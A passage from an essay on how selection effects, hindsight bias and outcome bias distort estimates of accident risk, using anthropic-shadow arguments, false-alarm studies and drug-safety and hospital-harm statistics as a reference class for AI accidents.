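If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, survivors should expect to see a frequency of 1 in 11, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They therefore reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend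 on our survival, such as observations of exploding stars in other galaxies.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but denies that it justifies correcting the historical frequency upward. Survivors who already know P should expect to see a frequency of 1 in 11, whereas we know the frequency and want to estimate P.

A small example makes the difference clearer. Suppose that life has lasted 11 periods and that geologists find one eruption, which was not fatal. Q is 0.1, and P is either 1/2 or 1/11. The evidence has two parts:

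| Evidence | Which value of P it favors |
|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow argument uses only the second row. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. In Thomas's analysis the two effects cancel, and with a long enough record the best estimate of P is close to the observed frequency.

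The dispute is about whether we can count our own survival as evidence, given that we could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about both planets' history. The only difference between them is who they are, and it's hard to see how that could be relevant to the rate of eruptions.

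Ordinary survivorship bias differs in how the survivors come to be studied. In another of Thomas's examples, someone picks ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost worthless as evidence for the diet, since people of that age would be available even if the diet were bad. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all ten had reached 100. Similarly, a company's 50 years without a disaster are stronger evidence that its products are safe if we chose the company at the start than if we chose it because it was still in business.

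Other replies start from general theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe the two main ones. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been randomly selected from some population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they favor hypotheses that make their own existence more likely. The two often disagree, but Jessica Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, found that they agree about the Cold War. In Taylor's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Under either assumption, survivors should put the probability that the risk was 99% at about 1.1%, because survival was 90 times as likely if the risk was 10%.

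These replies seem right, although they don't settle every question about such reasoning. Thomas concedes that one step, about when to match one's beliefs to known chances, will be controversial. Someone could also defend the anthropic shadow by treating their own existence today as certain whatever the rate of disaster, but then they could learn nothing about how dangerous a cold war was from having survived it.

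Even without the shadow, a clean record only limits how high the risk could be. Thomas reconsiders an estimate for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom had designed a method to avoid the shadow, and concluded with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas uses the full 13.7 billion years without one and gets 4.5 billion, roughly what the rule of three gives. By the same standard, five years without a fatal disaster from a new technology would rule out only yearly risks above about 45%, assuming the risk stays constant.

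### When missing harms outweigh famous ones

Two numbers determine whether a record makes harm look too common or too rare. The first is the share of harmful cases that anyone recognizes, and the second is how many times as likely a recognized harm is to be recorded as any other case. Their product is roughly the recording ratio, and the record understates harm when that product is below 1.

The earlier example of 10,000 treatments, in which 67% of the record was harmful, assumed that people recognized all 200 harmful ones. Suppose they recognized only 6% of them, or 12 treatments. The 6% is only an illustration here, since it comes from Hazell and Shakir's figure for individual reactions. If writers covered half of those 12 and one in 200 of the rest, the record would contain six treatments recognized as harmful and about 50 others. The apparent rate of harm would be about 11%, still more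 than five times the true rate of 2%. At these rates of coverage, more than 99% of the harms would have to go unrecognized before the record understated the rate of harm.

A complete register of the same 10,000 treatments would list 12 as harmful, a rate of 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the true rate. Every harm that people fail to recognize lowers this figure, and famous disasters can't inflate it because the register already includes every treatment. Good follow-up therefore matters even more for a complete cohort than for a news archive.

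People also recognize some kinds of harm more often than others. They recognize a large share of sudden and unusual injuries, such as missing limbs, but they recognized almost none of the deaths from encainide and flecainide until CAST. The same archive can therefore greatly exaggerate how often treatments cause strange birth defects and miss most treatments that cause a few more heart attacks. Multiplying its overall rate by a single correction factor would not fix both errors.

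## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of past cases

Even a case that passes all of these filters can mislead, because nearly everyone who reads about it already knows how it ended. This causes two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what people knew when they made it.

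Doctors who prescribed encainide to suppress extra heartbeats before the CAST trial had almost no chance of noticing that it killed patients. Someone who reads about the trial and thinks the doctors should have noticed anyway shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts that they couldn't have noticed, but thinks less of their judgment because patients died, shows outcome bias. Criticizing them for assuming that fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths shows neither bias, because nobody had tested that assumption and a critic could have said so before the trial.

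### Foresight and hindsight in the laboratory

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short passages about events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence saying how the war ended. Each group was given a different one of four possible outcomes, so three of the groups read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

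| Outcome | Average estimate, told no outcome | Average estimate, told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increases ranged from 3.6 points to 23.4 points, the latter for a British victory. Being told that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and the effect tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely. This is a problem for people reading about disasters, which usually seem unlikely beforehand.

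The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

Some of this could be reasonable, because a reader can learn something about wars of that kind from the result of one. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 9.2 points on average. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high.

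Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people using the version that tells participants to ignore the outcome. They found a clear effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same thing with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a d of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, which also failed to reproduce the effect.

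The wider literature supports an effect between these two figures. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, which means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so 0.39 may be a bit high for someone reading about past accidents. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. It described the effect as small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of no more than 7% to 27% of people, even in the conditions most favorable to it.

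The evidence supports a moderate average hindsight bias that varies a lot with the material, and it doesn't justify dismissing every claim that someone should have foreseen a disaster. Popular accounts often make the bias sound bigger than this. *Hindsight bias*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was.

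### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes affect people's opinion of a decision even when hindsight about the probabilities can't be the reason, so they told participants the probabilities. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty undergraduates rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once for a version in which the operation succeeded and once for a version in which the man died.

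The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in these ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven students' ratings also showed the bias.

Outcome bias has held up better than Fischhoff's result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could keep their answers consistent by remembering an earlier one. The effect was large (d between 0.77 and 1.1), and it was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

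In real life, an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. A reader who knows only that the shuttle exploded has some reason to suspect a bad decision, because the people in charge may have known things that the reader doesn't. Baron and Hershey accept this, and also observe that we seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. As a result, the most detailed studies of how people make risky decisions mostly concern decisions that failed, and the investigators knew about the failure when they began.

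### How outcomes get into the data on harm

These biases can affect statistics on harm as well as general impressions of history, because many of those statistics depend on experts who look back at a case and judge whether somebody made a mistake.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong under anesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent injury became temporary. They divided the cases between 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, and asked them to rate the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The ratings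 differed significantly in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The cases came from a project on closed legal claims against anesthesiologists. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project's leaders examined reviewer bias because their findings on substandard care depended on reviewers' assessments.

Suppose reviewers would rate the care appropriate in 70% of cases with temporary injuries (an invented figure). A drop of 31 points would leave 39% for the same care with permanent injuries, so the share not rated appropriate would roughly double, from 30% to 61%. Severe cases are also the most likely to enter the historical record, so a collection of famous disasters will probably show more apparent carelessness than a collection of mild accidents, even if the people involved were equally careful.

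The wording of the question can matter even more than the severity of the injury. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. Two years later the researchers Hayward and Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, in which doctors reviewed the patients' records. The table combines figures from KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* and from a critique of the study, Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*

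| What the reviewers' ratings implied | Share of deaths | Out of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal care could have prevented the death | 22.7% | about 25 |
| The death was probably or definitely preventable | 6% | about 7 |
| With optimal care, the patient would have lived at least three more months in good condition | 0.5% | less than 1 |

The highest figure, 22.7%, is 45 times the lowest, 0.5%, although both describe the same patients. Journalists applied the lowest figure to the whole country and reported 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. The share falls from 22.7% to 6% because the stricter question counts only deaths that were at least probably preventable, rather than all those that optimal care could have prevented. It falls again to 0.5% because most of the patients whom better care would probably have saved were too ill to live another three months in good condition. Hindsight bias can't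 explain the gap, since the reviewers knew in every case that the patient had died.

Leape, who had worked on one of the studies behind the official estimate, thought the three-month test was irrelevant, because an error is worth preventing even if the patient is about to die. The study was also small, and the 0.5% figure rests on judgments about roughly seven patients from a convenience sample of elderly veterans. Leape suspected that the reviewers knew about the controversy and wanted the problem to look smaller. But the middle figure of 6% is close to the 8% in the earlier research, and Hayward, quoted in *Patient Safety Alert*, agreed that the study supported the idea of "a big problem".

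The higher official estimate was no better supported. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of its sources, found that the original studies had not defined a preventable event or formally tested the reliability of reviewers' judgments of preventability. This doesn't establish which figure is right for AI, but anyone counting deaths from AI accidents will face the same choice. If triage software delays treatment for someone who would have died within a week, an analyst could reasonably count that as a death from AI or leave it out.

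### Two opposite mistakes about AI

Hindsight bias can raise or lower an estimate of AI accident risk, depending on what a reader infers from a disaster that looks foreseeable.

Disasters that look foreseeable in hindsight can lead readers to underestimate AI risk, because they may expect attentive developers to avoid such disasters. Suppose ten products in some class ended in disaster. Careful people could have foreseen four of these disasters, but eight look foreseeable now. If AI developers avoid every foreseeable disaster and are otherwise like their predecessors, they should have 60% as many disasters. A reader who thinks eight were foreseeable expects 20% as many. In the notation used earlier, this reader sets k to 0.2 instead of 0.6 and estimates AI risk at a third of what it should be.

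People ignored an obvious danger in at most four of the same eight disasters, but a pessimistic reader thinks they did so in all eight, and says that AI developers are ignoring warnings now too. This reading overestimates past negligence. It also assumes that today's warnings are as reliable as the old ones look, and the old ones look reliable partly because we know which came true.

Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that after a disaster, the signal that pointed to it is "always crystal clear", but that before the disaster the same signal is obscure and could mean several things.

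### What a warning is worth

How much a warning should worry us depends on how often similar warnings have been false. Suppose that 20 products in some class were harmful and 1,000 were harmless, and that somebody had warned about 18 of the harmful ones. A historian who studies the 20 disasters will find that 90% of them came with a warning, which sounds damning. But the share of warnings that were right also depends on the harmless products:

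| Harmless products that drew a warning | False warnings | Share of all warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 64% |
| 10% | 100 | 15% |
| 50% | 500 | 3% |

The historian has the same 20 files in every row. The earlier selection formula also applies here if we replace "an entry in the record" with "a warning". The formula needs two rates, but we can estimate only one of them from disasters, the share of harmful products that drew a warning.

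The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. In every case in the 2001 volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, tried to supply such examples. It draws on an earlier study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

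The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

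- the 1976 decision to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu
- a 1977 American rule that required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, as far as consumers' health was concerned
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88 cases and the science to be unsettled in another third. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation, disputes that considered only one of several risks, and measures that would have reduced one risk but increased another. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

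Four of the 88 alleged false alarms, or 4.5%, met the researchers' definition. This doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because the 88 leave out warnings that everyone accepts were right and false alarms that nobody wrote about. The 2001 volume has the opposite problem, since its editors chose cases in which the warning was right and the authorities failed to act. Combining the two lists doesn't help, because nobody knows what share of all true or all false warnings each contains. A usable rate would require a complete set of warnings, such as every alert that one agency received in a given decade, with a record of what became of each.

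The definition also excludes some alarms that most people would call false, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of overregulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are right should include it as a false alarm. Unsettled cases also make the count uncertain, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. If all of those cases turned out to be harmless, the list could contain more than 30 false alarms instead of four.

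Critics of precautionary regulation, whose books and articles supplied many of the 88 cases, put more weight on the harm done by false alarms. They argue that needless rules deprive people of useful products and that scares can themselves be dangerous. Some of them blamed the vaccine scare for falling vaccination rates in Britain and warned of a measles epidemic. The critic John Graham argued that precaution about nuclear power had left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders for nuclear plants were already falling, mainly for economic reasons, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They also suspect that some industries promote stories about false alarms to protect their products.

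The critics have a point about the definition. The chapter begins with the worry that precaution leads to overregulation of minor risks as well as regulation of nonexistent ones, but its test identifies only the nonexistent ones. It classes acid rain as a real risk, for instance, because acid rain damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, but a critic could accept that and still think the alarm was exaggerated. The critics' lists are no better for estimating the rate of false alarms. The critics picked cases to make a point, used differing criteria for a false alarm and often didn't state them clearly. Neither side has shown how often warnings are right, so people who cite ignored warnings to support a warning about AI still have to defend it on its own merits.

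### Reading a case without its ending

Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that used some method to reduce it than in other studies. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review, reports that warnings have no discernible effect but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias.

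Documents from the time can help readers judge a past decision by what was known when it was made. The 1976 swine flu program looks foolish now because 40 million Americans were vaccinated, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came, but documents from early that year make it look more reasonable. A new strain had infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and it resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. That belief may itself have reflected a selection effect, since a strain that infected a few people and died out could easily have escaped notice. Officials expected the vaccine to cost $135 million, compared with $3.9 billion in losses from the 1968 pandemic.

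The documents also support a criticism that doesn't depend on the outcome. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some officials apparently considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. They may have been right, but the committee could have discussed the idea properly with what it knew in March 1976.

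Interviews years later are a poor substitute for such documents. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people in another study that Fischhoff describes estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. When later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. AI developers and their critics could spare future historians this problem by writing down their probabilities now.

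Documents can still mislead if someone who knows the outcome selects them. An investigator looking for a memo that predicted the disaster will often find one, and may leave out fifty others that predicted different disasters. It is safer to collect every document from a fixed period, including warnings about events that never happened.

Another method is to hide the outcome from reviewers. An analyst could gather the early files on both harmful and harmless products, remove the names and outcomes, and ask reviewers how likely each product was to cause serious harm. If reviewers rated most of the harmless products as dangerous too, the harm from the others was less foreseeable than it looks today. This would work best with obscure cases, because reviewers would recognize famous ones. Most doctors, for example, would identify thalidomide from a description of a German sedative from the 1950s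 that relieved morning sickness.

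## Medicine as the reference class

Drug regulators list every drug they approve, whether or not anything later goes wrong with it. Medicine is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can count harms in a complete cohort instead of starting from famous cases. Estimates of the share of new drugs that had problems after approval still range from zero to about 70%, mainly because researchers define problems differently, so medicine has no single accident rate.

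### New drugs after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. They looked for withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious label warning) and safety communications (public notices about a newly identified risk). Three drugs (1.35%) left the market for safety reasons, and 71 (32%) had at least one of these three kinds of event.

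The two rates differ 24-fold, although they cover the same drugs, regulator and years. The lower rate is the share of drugs that proved too dangerous to sell, and the higher is roughly the share with an important risk found only after approval. Neither is quite an accident rate. A drug can injure thousands of people and stay on sale because it helps millions, and a warning can concern a risk that affects very few users.

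Canada's withdrawal rate looks about three times as high. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) found that 22 of the 528 new substances approved there from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, were later withdrawn. Counting only the 19 withdrawn strictly for safety reasons lowers the rate to 3.6%. Of the other three, two didn't work well enough to justify their harms, and the explanation for the third was vague. The 19 include troglitazone, a diabetes drug that never went on sale in Canada because of a price dispute. It damaged livers elsewhere, so it belongs in a rate per product but not in a rate per Canadian patient.

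Some of the gap between 1.35% and 4.2% may be due to chance. Three withdrawals out of 222 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.9%, which overlaps with the range of 2.5% to 5.9% that Lexchin gives for Canada.

### Waiting longer finds more harm

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, studied 548 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them, or 10.2%, had acquired a new boxed warning or left the market. Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of one or the other over 25 years. The 10.2% is lower because it includes drugs from the late 1990s that had hardly been on sale long enough for problems to appear.

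The 20% comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk at each age using only the drugs that had reached that age. Suppose that in each decade on sale, 10% of the drugs still without a warning get their first one. We have watched 100 drugs for 20 years and another 100 for ten. In their first decade, 20 of the 200 get a warning. We can observe the second decade only for the older drugs, and nine of the 90 still without a warning get one. The raw share is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, but the chance of a warning within 20 years is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The method assumes that newer drugs will get warnings at the same rate as older ones did at the same age.

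The same correction raised the withdrawal rate only from 2.9% to 4%, because half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction. Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, extended the research to drugs approved up to 2009. Of the 748 drugs in this larger group, 15.2% received a boxed warning and 4.3% left the market for safety reasons, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Warnings took longer than withdrawals, and half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years.

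This delay matters for current AI because it is so new. Among the drugs in the Downing cohort that had a safety event, only about a quarter had their first within two and a half years of approval. If AI products followed the same timetable, the number that had a safety event within two and a half years of release would have to be multiplied by about four to include later cases. Harms from AI may well appear sooner, since a popular AI product can gain more users in a month than most drugs do in a decade, but some would still take time to develop.

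### Approval routes and definitions

Drugs also differ in how they reach the market. The FDA grants accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a substitute measure, such as whether a tumor shrinks, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The heart drugs in the CAST trial had passed a similar test by reducing extra heartbeats. In the Downing cohort, drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many safety events as others, after adjustment for other characteristics. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had 1.9 times as many. Faster review did not always mean more events, however. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, perhaps because the quickest reviews went to drugs with the clearest data.

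Frank and colleagues found a similar hint that faster reviews miss more safety problems. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for quicker reviews, and the average approval time fell from 34 months to 16, according to Public Citizen's *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014). With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Frank and colleagues say they could not establish that the law caused the difference.

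The type of drug makes a bigger difference. Fricker, reporting on the Downing study for the cancer news site ecancer, gives rates of 60% for psychiatric drugs and 21.4% for drugs against cancer and blood diseases. The reference class "new drugs" therefore combines smaller classes whose rates differ almost threefold.

The most alarming figure is high mainly because it uses a broad definition of a safety action. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found that 36 of them (69.2%) later had some safety action. In 33 cases the FDA had added to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. There were only six new boxed warnings, four drugs with safety communications and two withdrawals (3.8%). Even if these all involved different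 drugs, only 12 of the 52 (23%) had the kind of event that Downing and colleagues counted. That is below the 32% for new drugs in general, though these cancer drugs also had less time for safety problems to emerge.

*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) coincidentally also reports a rate of 69.2%, for safety-related label changes among 214 drugs for rare diseases. None of the 214 left the market permanently for safety reasons. The closest case was ponatinib, which went off sale in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later for a narrower group of patients, for whom the benefits seemed to outweigh the risk. A withdrawal rate therefore depends on whether people can do without the product as well as on how dangerous it is. If businesses came to rely on an AI system that had no good substitute, they might keep using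 it after a string of accidents, and its record would show no withdrawal.

### What regulators do

Regulators are inconsistent in deciding when to require warnings or withdrawals. Lasser and colleagues give the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that can be dangerous to stop taking suddenly. Timolol got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three other beta blockers still had none. A researcher who compared these drugs by their warnings would have been measuring the FDA's labeling decisions rather than the drugs' safety. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a working paper on the timing of such warnings, makes a similar point about withdrawals, which are rare and may depend on things other than a drug's safety.

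A steady rate can also hide changes that cancel out. In Canada, between 3.9% and 4.4% of the drugs approved in each five-year period eventually left the market. Reported adverse reactions grew ninefold from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Lexchin suggests that Canada may have become better at finding harmful drugs after approval and worse at stopping them before approval. The published data can't distinguish this from no change.

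More recent American figures are just as hard to interpret. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA wider powers to monitor drugs after approval. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared drugs approved before and after the change. The FDA took some safety action within five years on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on within five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The later drugs may have been safer, or of kinds that attract fewer warnings.

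Closer monitoring might raise the rate of safety actions. In the study of 52 cancer drugs, 12 of the 13 that required further studies with a safety analysis later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that harm is more likely to be found when researchers look for it. That's plausible, but the FDA may also have required these analyses for drugs that already looked risky.

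### Withdrawals without a denominator

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, compiled a much longer list of failures. They searched regulators' websites, international databases and textbooks for products withdrawn anywhere in the world, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. They had no count of the products that stayed on sale, so we can't calculate a withdrawal rate from the list.

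Some entries in the numerator are doubtful too. For 330 of the withdrawals, or 71%, the best evidence was anecdotal, mostly reports of patients who fell ill after taking the drug. Such reports can lead to the withdrawal of a harmless drug if the illnesses were coincidental, and they would probably not have revealed the harm from the heart drugs in CAST. The evidence has since improved. Case reports were the basis for 85% of the withdrawals of drugs launched in the 1950s, but only 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008.

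Countries also disagreed about which products to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew fewer products than those elsewhere, which Onakpoya and colleagues link to weaker systems for monitoring drugs. The same drug can therefore count as a harm in one country's records and as a success in another's.

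The list is better evidence about timing. The median time on sale before a product's first withdrawal was 18 years, or ten years for products launched after 1960. In Lexchin's cohort the median was three and a half years, partly because some of the Canadian drugs had been on the market for little more than three years when the study ended, so it couldn't include their later withdrawals. A complete cohort provides the right denominator for a withdrawal rate, but researchers still have to follow it for decades to count all the withdrawals.

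### Harm per hospital stay

Hospital data give a rate of harm per occasion of care rather than per product. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) reviewed a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records for signs of harm, and doctors then decided whether medical care had caused or contributed to an injury.

| What counts as harm | Admissions affected | Share |
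|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | about 663 | 23.6% |
| A preventable adverse event | 191 | 6.8% |
| A preventable event that was serious or worse | 29 | 1.0% |
| A preventable death | 1 | 0.04% |

An AI accident doesn't have to be preventable to count, so the closest match is the overall rate of harm in Massachusetts, 23.6%. The other rows are more useful for estimating how much harm better practice could avoid, but they depend on reviewers' judgments of what was preventable. *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, a study by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found almost the same overall rate, 25%, among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Its reviewers judged 43% of the harmful events preventable, compared with 22.7% in Massachusetts, so the rate of preventable harm was 13% instead of 6.8%. The Medicare patients may have had more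 preventable injuries, or the reviewers may have been more willing to call an injury preventable.

How researchers look for harm can matter more than which definition they use. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) applied three methods to the same 795 patient records from three hospitals with strong safety programs. The hospitals' own voluntary reports contained four adverse events. A government method that scans billing codes found 35, and a careful review of the records, much like the one in Massachusetts, found 354. The voluntary reports alone would give a rate of about one adverse event per 200 admissions, while the record review found nearly one for every two.

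Hospitals have since improved at recording harm, though perhaps not by much. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed half of the events in the Medicare study, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, narrow criteria are also much of the reason a famous 1991 study found adverse events in only 3.7% of admissions. The rise from 3.7% to 23.6% therefore doesn't show that hospitals became six times as dangerous.

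A hospital stay also includes many treatments. If a typical stay involved 30 (a guess), each with the same independent chance of causing harm, a chance of about 0.9% per treatment would be enough to affect 23.6% of stays. AI error rates likewise depend on whether we count steps or whole jobs. A system that makes a harmful error in one step out of 1,000 will make at least one such error in about a quarter of its 300-step jobs.

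### Treatments that were no better

Medical researchers have also measured how often well-meant, established practices turn out to be no better than older or lesser ones. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, found 396 such results, called reversals, among 3,017 randomized trials in leading journals. That is 13% of the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, about 24% were reversals.

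Many reversed practices were useless rather than harmful, but some did harm. For example, hospitals put tight stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. But 5% of the patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others.

The 24% is probably too high for established practices as a whole. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they doubt than one that obviously works, such as setting a broken leg. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* found a lower rate in cancer medicine, 13% (64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices).

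*New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four complete series of publicly funded trials that compared new treatments with the ones doctors were already using. According to Cochrane, which published the review, the series contained 743 trials and 297,744 patients. On average, very slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the old ones. Djulbegovic called this pattern "almost symmetrical" (quoted in University of South Florida, 2012).

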